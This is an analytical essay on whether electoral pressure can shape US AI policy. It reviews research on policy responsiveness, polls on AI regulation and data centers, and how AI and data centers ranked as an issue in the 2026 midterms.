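This doesn't prove that ordinary people have influence. Enns also simulated a government that responded only to the rich, and his corrected method wrongly indicated that it responded to the poor as well. He concludes that we can't determine from these data which income group policy follows. His earlier article, *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), showed that policy ends up roughly where it would if officials represented middle-income people and ignored the rich, even on issues where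 the two groups differ.

The argument about electoral pressure on AI policy sets the general public against an industry, so the dispute between income groups matters less here. The preferences of the public and business are also much easier to separate, with almost no correlation between them in Gilens's data. Enns found that support from either group made a policy more likely to be adopted. With support measured on scales from 0 to 1, the coefficients were 3.11 for the public and 2.37 for business, a difference that was not statistically significant. Business therefore has influence, but these results show no sign that it cancels out the public's.

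Two limitations could make this too optimistic for AI. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, so the study doesn't measure the influence of billionaires who can finance a super PAC. Branham and colleagues also observe that pollsters tend to ask about prominent issues, so the data probably contain few of the obscure technical decisions on which Culpepper expects business to win. Gilens and Page find a similar idea in the earlier work of political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. In *Degrees of Democracy* (2010), Soroka and Wlezien found that governments in three Western democracies are more likely to respond to the public on prominent issues. A rule about evaluating models before companies use them internally could stay obscure even if AI became a prominent issue.

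Even popular policy changes often fail. Bashir calculates that when at least 80% of median-income Americans favoured a change, it happened 47% of the time, compared with 52% when at least 80% of affluent Americans did. This bias towards the status quo makes new federal rules for frontier AI developers harder to pass, but it also makes it harder for the industry to get Congress to preempt state laws.

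### Voters who punish the wrong thing

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels are sceptical for a different reason. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they doubt that voters have the kind of policy preferences that elections could transmit to government. They argue that most people vote according to their party and social identity, and often take their opinions on issues from the party they support. They also argue that voters punish governments for events outside anybody's control. In their most famous example, they estimate that a series of shark attacks in New Jersey in the summer of 1916 reduced President Woodrow Wilson's vote share in the beach counties by about three percentage points.

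Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later disputed the shark result after looking at many more attacks and elections and finding little evidence of an effect. Achen and Bartels's point about parties is more worrying for advocates of AI regulation. If they are right, today's bipartisan concern could split along party lines as soon as a popular leader told one party's supporters that AI safety was a hoax. Voters might also punish a president for AI-related unemployment without caring which AI policy the next one had. Elections would then give officials a reason to fear the effects of AI, but little guidance about what to do.

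Even when most voters follow their party, a small minority who don't may be enough to decide a close race.

### When an issue public decides a race

In a hypothetical election with 100,000 voters, 3% consider AI the most important issue. Those 3,000 people would normally split evenly between the two candidates. In this election, one candidate favours regulating AI and the other opposes it, and 70% of the 3,000 back the first. She gets 2,100 of their votes instead of 1,500, and her opponent gets 900.

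Only 600 people, or 0.6% of the electorate, have switched. But each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 1,200 votes, or 1.2 percentage points. In general, the change in the margin is twice the issue public's share of the electorate, multiplied by the increase in the share of it that backs the candidate:

| Share of voters who put AI first | 60% back the candidate | 70% | 90% |
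|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 3% | 0.6 points | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 10% | 2 points | 4 points | 8 points |

If the candidate would otherwise have lost by 49.5% to 50.5%, she now wins by 50.1% to 49.9%. If she would have lost by 48% to 52%, she still loses, and if she would have won anyway, the AI voters only increase her margin.

If the winner's margin in every state had been 1.2 points smaller, he would have been denied an Electoral College majority in the 2020 presidential election but not in 2024. Nearly every state gives all its Electoral College votes to the candidate who wins there. In 2020 Joe Biden won Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin by less than 0.7 points each, and without those three states he would not have had a majority. In 2024 Donald Trump would have lost Wisconsin, which he won by 0.9 points, but he would have kept Michigan and Pennsylvania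 and still become president.

The calculation can overstate these voters' effect on the election. If 70% of them would have supported the candidate anyway because they belong to her party, AI has not changed those votes. If both candidates promise regulation, the issue gives voters no reason to switch. Opponents of regulation may also have an issue public, such as construction workers who depend on data centers, and the two groups' votes could cancel out. Someone who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, but someone who would otherwise have stayed home changes it by only one.

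Candidates don't know in advance how close a race will be. One who leads by three points in the polls might easily lose, so she has a reason to court voters who care strongly about AI, even if she turns out not to need them. A small group of such voters can therefore influence candidates in many more races than it decides.

The same voters also have more influence in a primary. Suppose a state has a million voters in November, and AI is the top issue for 30,000 of them, half of whom are Democrats. If 200,000 people vote in the Democratic primary and all 15,000 take part, they make up 7.5% of the primary electorate. If one candidate's share of their votes rose from 50% to 70%, the margin between two candidates would move by three points. The same shift could matter even more in a crowded field, where someone can finish first with a quarter of the vote.

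### The case for the 2028 primaries

Herd focuses on the presidential primaries mainly because he expects every nominee to sound cautious about AI by the general election. Voters already distrust AI, so sounding cautious will be easy and will reveal little about what a candidate would do in office. Voters have a more useful choice in the primaries, when each party still has several candidates and some may be sincere. Trump cannot run again, so neither party will have a sitting president to renominate. Herd also thinks that a president could slow development without waiting for Congress, and that much of the probability in the most careful AI forecasts falls in the 2029–2033 term. He wants people to spend the time until the end of 2027 finding suitable candidates or persuading existing ones.

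One commenter objected that AI ranked too low among voters' concerns to decide many primary votes, and that party establishments often settle on a candidate before voters have much say. Herd largely accepted the first point, writing that AI probably won't be among the public's top one or two concerns by the primaries, but he added that concerns are so fragmented that it may not need to be. In the poll the commenter cited, immigration was the top issue for only 7% of voters. If AI were the top issue for as many voters, and they split 70 to 30 between two candidates, they would move the race by 2.8 points. Herd thinks this would be enough to change what candidates say and whom they hire.

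Herd is relying on opinion to change quickly, as it did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. That comparison may be too hopeful. The virus threatened nearly everybody within a few weeks, whereas job losses from AI could arrive in one occupation at a time, and perhaps after the primaries. If party establishments do choose the nominees, Herd would try to persuade the establishments instead, which would be influencing elites rather than applying electoral pressure.

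Fear for his own family may not move a president to act on AI the way it deterred leaders from nuclear war, because the danger is less clear. The commenter who expected it to, whatever voters felt, argued that no leader has ever started a nuclear war between the great powers because even leaders who survived would have suffered badly along with their families. But those leaders had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A president who asks whether advanced AI would be just as deadly will get conflicting answers from experts, and some of them will point out that China is building it too.

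If the commenter is right, a president could regulate AI even if the public didn't care about it. The president's beliefs would then matter a great deal, and because voters choose the president, this is a reason to take Herd's advice. Matsusaka's results fit this view, at least if presidents, like legislators, follow their own ideology more than public opinion.

Voters would still have to work out what candidates believe. Herd is fairly relaxed about this because he thinks people who repeatedly say they are worried about AI tend to become worried, especially if they hire advisers who already are. A third commenter noted that prediction markets gave at least an 80% chance that the next president would be one of 10 to 20 leading contenders. Educating those contenders therefore seems more practical than looking for an unknown candidate who already agrees.

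The same commenter's descriptions of the contenders show that a politician can doubt AI's importance and still favor strict limits on it. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of the House, has proposed stopping all data center construction until Congress passes a long list of laws, including one requiring review of AI models before release. The commenter says she regards AI as a bubble, whereas Vice President JD Vance believes AI will be extremely important but has tended to dismiss safety concerns. A primary voter who wants slower frontier development might therefore do better with a candidate who takes AI less seriously.

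## What Americans want from AI policy

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 consistently show that most Americans worry about AI and want more regulation of it. Results vary much more on particular measures, and some of the most quoted numbers depend heavily on which alternative the pollster offered.

The Pew Research Center, Gallup and the AP-NORC Center (a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago) don't campaign on AI, and they invite randomly selected people to take their surveys. Many cheaper polls use opt-in panels, whose members signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards.

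### Concern about AI and its speed

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52% by August 2023. Opinion about AI can therefore change within months, as Herd hopes it will before the 2028 primaries, but the concerned share has stayed within two points of 52% since August 2023, even as models have become far more capable.

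Other questions show more recent change. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a series with Bentley University, reports that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but close to the 40% who thought so in 2023. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Pew also found that 71% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

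Nearly two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 63% said it was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said too slowly, and 16% weren't sure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). AP-NORC put a similar question to 2,140 adults in September, and almost all of them gave an opinion: 64% said too quickly, 27% about right, and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The polls were seven months apart, but the comparison suggests that people without a firm view mostly say the pace is about right or too slow when they have to choose.

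### Support for rules

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, notes that the survey didn't explore which rules people had in mind. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious interest in getting this result, since former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded the think tank to keep the United States ahead in technology.

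Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly found in September 2026 that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July and found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Some specific measures that sound as if they have few drawbacks also have broad support. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 89% favoured making companies publish the results of safety tests and 80% favoured letting the federal government block a risky system.

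Groups with a stake in the debate find similar majorities, but their questions need closer reading. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in panels in June 2026. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 78% chose mandatory safety and security standards, 8% chose no regulation, and 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters give them, and the one about the off switch didn't mention any drawbacks or how to build it.

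*AI Safety Toplines* (2025), from the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, reports that 76% of 2,000 adults wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release. The published results list this question right after one about whether AI could soon be used to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. If respondents saw the questions in that order, the earlier one probably increased the share who wanted proof of safety.

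The Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative research group that opposes preemption, surveyed almost 6,200 people nationally and in six mostly Republican states. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children. While 69% supported major fines for a company whose AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, only 43% supported them for one whose AI gave a student incorrect study help, so respondents were at least distinguishing between harms rather than approving every penalty.

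The consumer group Public Citizen, which campaigns against large technology companies, lists about two dozen polls by other organisations in *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), including five from the AI Policy Institute. Most of the polls concern regulation, distrust or a slower pace, so they don't establish the report's conclusion that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment."

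### Where Democrats and Republicans differ

The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", and they are small on its main questions. 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, and 72% of each party supported mandatory safety testing before release. In Gallup's survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep safety rules even if they slowed AI development.

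But Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats and only 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. The parties seem to agree more on safeguards than on the government's performance, probably because a Republican who says the government has done too little is criticising the Trump administration. Pew's polling supports this explanation. In 2024, under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, it was 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats.

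Opinion on the pace of AI may also be starting to divide by party. In a poll that ended on June 1, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown that month, and that Trump has resisted one because he fears China would gain an advantage. Republican voters may have followed Trump, as Achen and Bartels would predict, but two polls with different wording and samples can't establish that.

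Republicans care more about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats care more about environmental harm. But about eight in ten adults say it is extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and Democrats and Republicans hardly differ on this.

Different types of poll disagree on whether younger or older Americans worry more about AI. Pew found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over, and AP-NORC also found more worry among the young. The AI Policy Institute, which uses an opt-in panel, found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. YouGov, which also uses an opt-in panel, found younger adults slightly more relaxed about the pace of AI. Opt-in panels are often least reliable for young adults, so Pew and AP-NORC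 are probably more accurate here. Age groups differ little on regulation. In Annenberg's survey, 74% of the youngest group and 70% of the oldest said the government had done too little.

### Who should regulate

Americans want AI regulation but have little faith in the people who would write it. In Gallup's survey, 54% said the government should create the rules and 53% said companies should create a shared set together (people could evidently choose both). For safety testing, 72% chose independent experts and 48% chose the government. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, likewise found that people most trusted independent experts to regulate AI. Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies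 to develop it responsibly. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party on AI.

Polls on federal versus state regulation of AI seem to contradict each other. According to Public Citizen, a May 2025 poll for the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media found that voters trusted the states over the federal government on AI regulation by more than three to one. But when Annenberg asked in early 2026 who should take the lead, 52% said the federal government, 15% said the states and 33% weren't sure.

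A question with more options helps reconcile these polls. The AI Policy Institute found that 16% would bar states from regulating AI, 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 50% would let states regulate until Congress passes a law. Even among Republicans, only 20% would bar the states. Preempting state laws without replacing them would therefore be unpopular, but half of these voters might accept preemption as part of a real federal law, which gives the industry more room to bargain than it would appear from the headline numbers.

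### Data centers

Opposition to new local data centers has grown quickly. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of people who would oppose new data centers in their area rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July, while the share who would support them fell from 21% to 14%. Among Republicans, opposition rose from 39% to 54%. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people both times, so a different mix of respondents probably didn't cause the change.

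In March, Quinnipiac had already found that 65% of respondents opposed an AI data center in their community, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). That is 16 points above Annenberg's figure from about the same time. Much of the gap is probably due to Annenberg offering a neutral answer, which 30% chose. Someone comparing Annenberg's spring poll with a summer poll that had no neutral answer could mistake this difference in wording for a large rise in opposition.

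Many opponents of data centers would accept them under certain conditions. When the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between banning local data centers and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, the ban won 57% to 21%. When the alternative was data centers with guardrails, including security standards and job protections, the ban lost 47% to 38%. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to an argument for building more data centers. A promise to protect consumers and make technology companies pay their share scored a net 44 points, while a call to slow or stop construction scored a net 4.

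### How firm the opinions are

Support for stopping frontier development changes even more depending on the alternatives offered. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that advocates strict limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until companies prove the technology safe. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's and no regulation, and then between the ban and mandatory standards. The table compares these results with those from Quinnipiac's four-option question and the polling that OpenAI's Chris Lehane cites.

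| Measure | Alternative | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Pause until proven safe | none stated | 64% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | no regulation | 63% |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated | slowing down (47%) or two other options | 30% |
| Pause | continued development, mostly with stronger safeguards | 24% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | mandatory standards | 21% |

Campaigners can accurately cite more than 60% support for a pause among Americans, and OpenAI about a quarter. The lower figures are a better guide to what would happen in Congress, where a pause would have to compete with milder bills. Still, 77% in Quinnipiac's poll wanted companies to stop or slow down, so support for milder measures doesn't mean people are happy with the current pace.

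Support for AI rules should be weaker when a survey question mentions a drawback, but the drawback is usually slower AI development. That is hardly a drawback to the majority who already think AI is moving too fast. The possibility of losing to China is a more demanding test. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that, in a February survey of 1,741 registered voters, respondents still preferred rules even if the United States might lose its lead as a result.

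The answers to such questions depend on their wording, though. In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll that Public Citizen cites, 75% preferred a careful approach over racing to be first, but the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Toscano and Stone showed people an unattributed statement by Trump's AI adviser David Sacks about helping American companies win by "getting a lot of red tape out of the way". More people agreed (35%) than disagreed (21%). Gallup found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many Americans seem to want both safety rules and the lead over China, so a politician on either side could appeal to one of these wishes.

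The share of people with no opinion also suggests where views are weak. Only 1% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whether the government had done too much or too little, but a third couldn't choose between federal and state leadership, and 30% didn't know how AI would affect competition with China. When the Institute for Family Studies asked in November 2025 about adding preemption to a defence bill, 57% opposed it and 19% supported it. About a quarter of respondents, and nearly a third of Trump voters, took neither side.

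Annenberg also checked whether individuals gave consistent answers four months apart. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.55 on data centers and 0.64 on AI's expected impact on the country, where 1 would mean a perfect match in people's relative positions and 0 no relationship. Even answers about how often people used AI had a correlation of only 0.66, so some of the apparent inconsistency is probably ordinary survey noise, or people using AI more or less than before. Annenberg gives no such correlation for its regulation question, but the share answering "too little" went from 65% to 68%, a change within the margin of error.

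### Choosing between whole proposals

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied what people prioritize in AI regulation when they have to make trade-offs. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person chose between hypothetical proposals in nine pairs, which covered regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

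Across all seven countries, proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation. This effect was about four times as large as that of either of the other two features. Americans' preference for safety was among the strongest. They also preferred government authority to company authority, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Left-right ideology didn't affect these choices, which is consistent with the small party gaps in polls about specific safeguards.

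The 12-point gap is much smaller than Gallup's 80% to 9%, partly because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs, so the aim couldn't decide the choice. Leaving out those pairs widens the gap to about 21 points (12 divided by 0.57), or roughly 60% to 40%. The main analysis also included people who failed an attention check, and their careless answers would tend to shrink the gap. Even so, support for safety rules looks less overwhelming when people also have to weigh who makes the rules and where they apply.

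The study also didn't cover the training of frontier models or measure what people would give up for safety. It found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. If Gilens and Page are right that policy follows the preferences of the affluent, the public's preference for safety may influence policy less than its size suggests.

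### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out nearer worries?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested some critics' fear that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from problems such as discrimination and misinformation. Its three online experiments included 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines about catastrophic risks, while others read about present harms or AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more throughout.

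Recent polls also show that people hold both kinds of concern. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. An advocate can therefore talk about catastrophic risks without making the public care less about jobs or children. But the experiments measured concern after people had read a few headlines, so they can't show whether the two causes would compete for money, press coverage or time in Congress.

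### What a politician could rely on

The politically safest position is to require developers of powerful AI to test their systems and meet safety standards. Across eight differently worded questions on federal oversight, the AI Policy Institute found support between 59% and 78%. Support was lowest, at 59%, for national-security testing by the government, which 23% opposed. Polls by organisations without a stake in the result also found support for such requirements, and majorities of both parties favour them. Liability for harms to children also looks safe, since it has strong support among both Trump and Harris voters.

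Backing a ban on more powerful AI would be a bigger risk for a politician, because much of the ban's support disappears when voters can choose standards instead. A ban on local data centers has the same weakness, although opposition to the centers is rising. Voters also do not have settled views on which agency should be in charge, how powerful a model must be before rules apply, or what should happen when a model fails a test. Culpepper expects business to win on obscure details like these.

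Toscano and Stone tested whether a candidate's position on AI would affect votes. They randomly assigned each person to hear that a Democratic or Republican candidate supported one of three AI policies, then asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who supported limits on state regulation, but many in Michigan and Louisiana said it made them less likely to vote for one. Toscano and Stone advise readers to be somewhat skeptical when people say they would switch votes. Respondents also knew only the candidate's party and position on one AI policy.

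## How AI ranks among the issues Americans vote on

Polls from autumn 2026 suggest that AI affected the votes of about 1% of Americans or of more than half, depending on the question. In a top-issue question, people name or pick the single most important issue. In a factor question, they rate how much one named issue mattered to their vote, and they can give any number of issues the same rating. Much of the dispute over whether the midterms were an "AI election" comes from comparing answers to these two kinds of question.

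### Three results from one autumn

The lowest figure is the 1% that Brent Buchanan reported for his polling firm, Cygnal, a week after the election. He called AI "literally the bottom option", so people presumably chose from a list of things that drove their vote. Mills, who quotes him, gives neither the question's exact wording nor the other options. The other options matter because any that covered part of the same worry, such as jobs or electricity prices, would draw answers away from AI.

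In October, an NBC News poll found that 3% of voters considered AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. The largest group named the cost of living. Christian Britschgi writes in the libertarian magazine Reason that commentators seized on the 3% to play down the issue just before the election. Neither he nor Mills gives a sample size. If each poll had 1,000 respondents, Cygnal's 1% would be ten people and NBC's 3% would be thirty, so the difference between the two polls is too small to mean much.

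The high figure comes from the networks' exit polls. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that in NBC's version, 23% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major one. Lundry also cites exit polls from CBS News and the Associated Press (AP). All three draw on a single Voter Poll that the research firm SSRS (2026) conducted for the AP and the major networks, so their figures naturally agree, but Lundry counts them as separate surveys.

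Most of the interviews took place away from polling places. *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* (2026), an AP guide published by WGAU, describes a plan for about 75,000 interviews in all 50 states between October 22 and election day, and about 25,000 more outside polling places in 15 states. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) shows roughly 79,500 answers to many of the national questions and about half as many to others, so random error is tiny.

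The results could also be skewed because 52,414 interviews came from a partly opt-in panel run by the polling company Verasight (2026). ABC News' *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll* (2026) explains that SSRS weights the results to match the actual vote. This corrects the balance between the parties, but it wouldn't help if panel members followed AI news more closely than other voters did.

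### Why all three can be true

Factor questions let people say that nearly every issue mattered. In the NBC exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran, 73% of immigration enforcement, and 56% of AI and data centers. These shares add up to 382%, so the average voter called almost four of the five issues crucial or major factors. When a question allows only one answer, the shares can't add up to more than 100%.

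The NBC poll and the exit poll are easy to reconcile if they reached similar people. In that case, out of every 100 voters, 56 thought data centers were at least a major factor, including 23 who thought they were crucial, and 3 ranked them above every other issue. About one in eight of the voters who called the issue crucial would also have ranked it first.

Almost all voters in the Voter Poll called the cost of living an important factor, but they were divided when asked to choose a top issue. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 said the state of democracy, which left only about 3 in 10 for all other issues combined.

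Pollsters can also let people choose several issues. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) asked 3,000 midterm voters for the five issues that most affected their vote for Congress. Inflation and the cost of living came first with 60%, followed by jobs and the economy with 39%. About a third chose each of health care, corruption, and Social Security and Medicare, and 30% chose immigration. AI was not among these top six. Corruption was level with the cost of living in the exit poll's factor question, but here little more than half as many voters chose it, which suggests that factor questions make issues look more equal than they are.

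Answers to factor questions also depend on how the question is asked. Lundry describes a late October survey of 1,952 registered voters, which TrueDot.ai conducted and OpenAI paid for. Only 3% named data centers as the most important issue in their vote, ranking data centers 14th out of 15 issues. TrueDot.ai then randomly split the sample in half and asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote; 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centers had influenced them.

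With nearly 1,000 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than five points, and this gap was 24. The direct question probably prompts people to give some importance to an issue they had hardly considered. The version with a filter may understate the issue's importance, because some people say no to finish a survey faster. OpenAI needs data centers and had an interest in the lower number, but that doesn't explain a difference between two random halves of the same sample. The exit poll didn't let people say no first, as far as the published results show, and its 56% is close to TrueDot.ai's 57%. With a filter, the exit poll's figure might well have been nearer a third.

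| Pollster | What people judged | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnal | what drove their vote | AI | 1% |
| NBC News, October | most important issue facing the country | AI data centers | 3% |
| TrueDot.ai | most important issue in their vote | data centers | 3% |
| TrueDot.ai | influence on their vote, with a filter | data centers | 33% |
| SSRS, for NBC News | crucial or major factor in their vote | AI and data centers | 56% |
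| TrueDot.ai | influence on their vote, without a filter | data centers | 57% |

### AI and data centers are different subjects

Cygnal's result is about AI itself, while the other results are wholly or partly about data centers. A person might use a chatbot every day and still oppose a data center planned next door, or expect to lose a job to AI while living far from any data center.

Voters are more likely to oppose data centers closer to home. In a Stockton University poll that Lundry cites, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. When TrueDot.ai asked what worried people about data centers, 23% said higher electricity bills, 15% said harms from AI, 15% said strain on the power grid, and 13% said water use. We therefore can't assume that everyone in the 56% is a voter who cares how companies train AI models.

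But the two subjects overlap. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" buildings where nobody works, and some apparently wondered whether the centers would expand surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, argued in the same webinar that wider anxieties about AI shape how people see the buildings. If he is right, some people who complain about a data center are also expressing a view about AI, and a poll with questions only about AI will miss them.

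### Caring about an issue without switching votes

Voters can consider data centers crucial and still vote as they otherwise would have. In the exit poll, 76% of voters opposed having a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents backed Democratic candidates, but Republicans voted overwhelmingly for their own party despite their opposition to data centers.

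Few Republicans could have switched parties over data centers, since the exit poll found that only 6% of them voted for a Democrat for the House. Even if all of those voters opposed data centers, they would make up only about a tenth of Republican opponents. Even fewer Democrats could have switched, since 98% voted for their own party. Any switching over the issue would therefore have had to come mainly from independents, who were a third of the electorate.

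This doesn't prove that the issue had no effect on Republicans. Britschgi thinks candidates of both parties turned against data centers, which made it hard for voters to tell them apart on the issue. Republicans who opposed a local data center may have had a Republican candidate who opposed it too, in which case the issue changed what candidates said without changing how people voted.

Many voters were also thinking mainly about the president. In July, 42% of registered voters told the Pew Research Center they saw their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump, and 22% saw it as a vote for him (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Someone who had already decided to vote against Trump could easily add data centers to their reasons afterwards.

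### What people name without a list

The same Pew survey included an open-ended question, which avoids the problem of choosing which issues to offer. Daniller and colleagues asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted the candidates for Congress in their district to talk about. Of the 2,779 registered voters surveyed, 29% named something economic, including 15% who named the cost of living. Government ethics and reform followed with 9%, immigration with 7%, health care with 5%, and foreign policy and Trump with 4% each. Pew lists only answers that at least 4% of voters gave, and AI is not among them. This is consistent with the 3% in NBC's October poll, although wanting to hear about an issue is not the same as voting on it.

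For decades, Gallup has asked Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. AI did not appear in the latest results when McGuire wrote his commentary earlier in 2026. An AP-NORC survey before the election also put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

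Electoral pressure depends on what officials expect voters to care about, and few senior congressional staff expect AI to be among voters' top issues. In spring 2026, Punchbowl News asked senior staff which issues would be most important to Americans in choosing whom to vote for in November. Each could pick three. Inflation and the cost of living was picked by 93%, and AI or data centers by 6%, ninth of the ten issues listed. Democratic and Republican staff picked AI at similar rates (7% and 5%) but differed widely on health care (55% and 20%).

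The staff were right about the top issue, but they may have underestimated how many voters would at least consider data centers. Some politicians seem to have noticed the change before November. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, pointed out at the *Newsweek* webinar that Texas governor Greg Abbott and Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro both grew more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public resistance but said he hadn't seen their internal polling. If he is right, an issue can worry governors even when few voters rank it first.

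### The trend since 2024

AI has become more important to voters since 2024, when it hardly mattered to them. McGuire calls AI policy "a total nonfactor" in that year's presidential election. Britschgi says nobody would have named data centers as their top issue in 2024, and that data centers were still practically a non-issue in 2025. Neither cites a 2024 poll, but the claims are plausible because pollsters rarely list an issue that nobody is discussing. By 2026 pollsters were very interested in data centers, and Lundry counts 145 polls on them that year.

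The share naming AI as their top issue rose from roughly zero to 3% in two years. The 56% on the factor question can't be compared with a 2024 figure from the same survey, because SSRS and its partners only launched the Voter Poll in 2025.

Most of the growth in public concern about AI seems to come from data centers. According to Pew, the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely moved since August 2023. But *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that the share who are extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects rose from 41% to 53% in a year. Democrats account for much of that increase. Voters seem to have reacted when the industry wanted to build data centers near them, and better AI apparently doesn't make them care more by itself.

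Daniller and colleagues found that in July, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share for any of twelve policy areas. The next highest was 33%, for the budget deficit. Those who did choose a party were split almost evenly.

The Democrats may since have gained an advantage on data centers. They led by 21 points on the issue among voters in battleground areas in a Hart Research exit poll, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, a campaign group with an interest in the result, promoted it. The two polls surveyed different people on different subjects, so comparing them can't show how much opinion changed between July and November.

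### When AI hides inside another issue

Lundry argues that the midterms were about affordability, and that data centers were the part of the problem voters could see and vote against. Britschgi also thinks anger about data centers adds to a broader anger about prices. If they are right, some of the people who named the cost of living were partly complaining about AI, and the 3% is too low.

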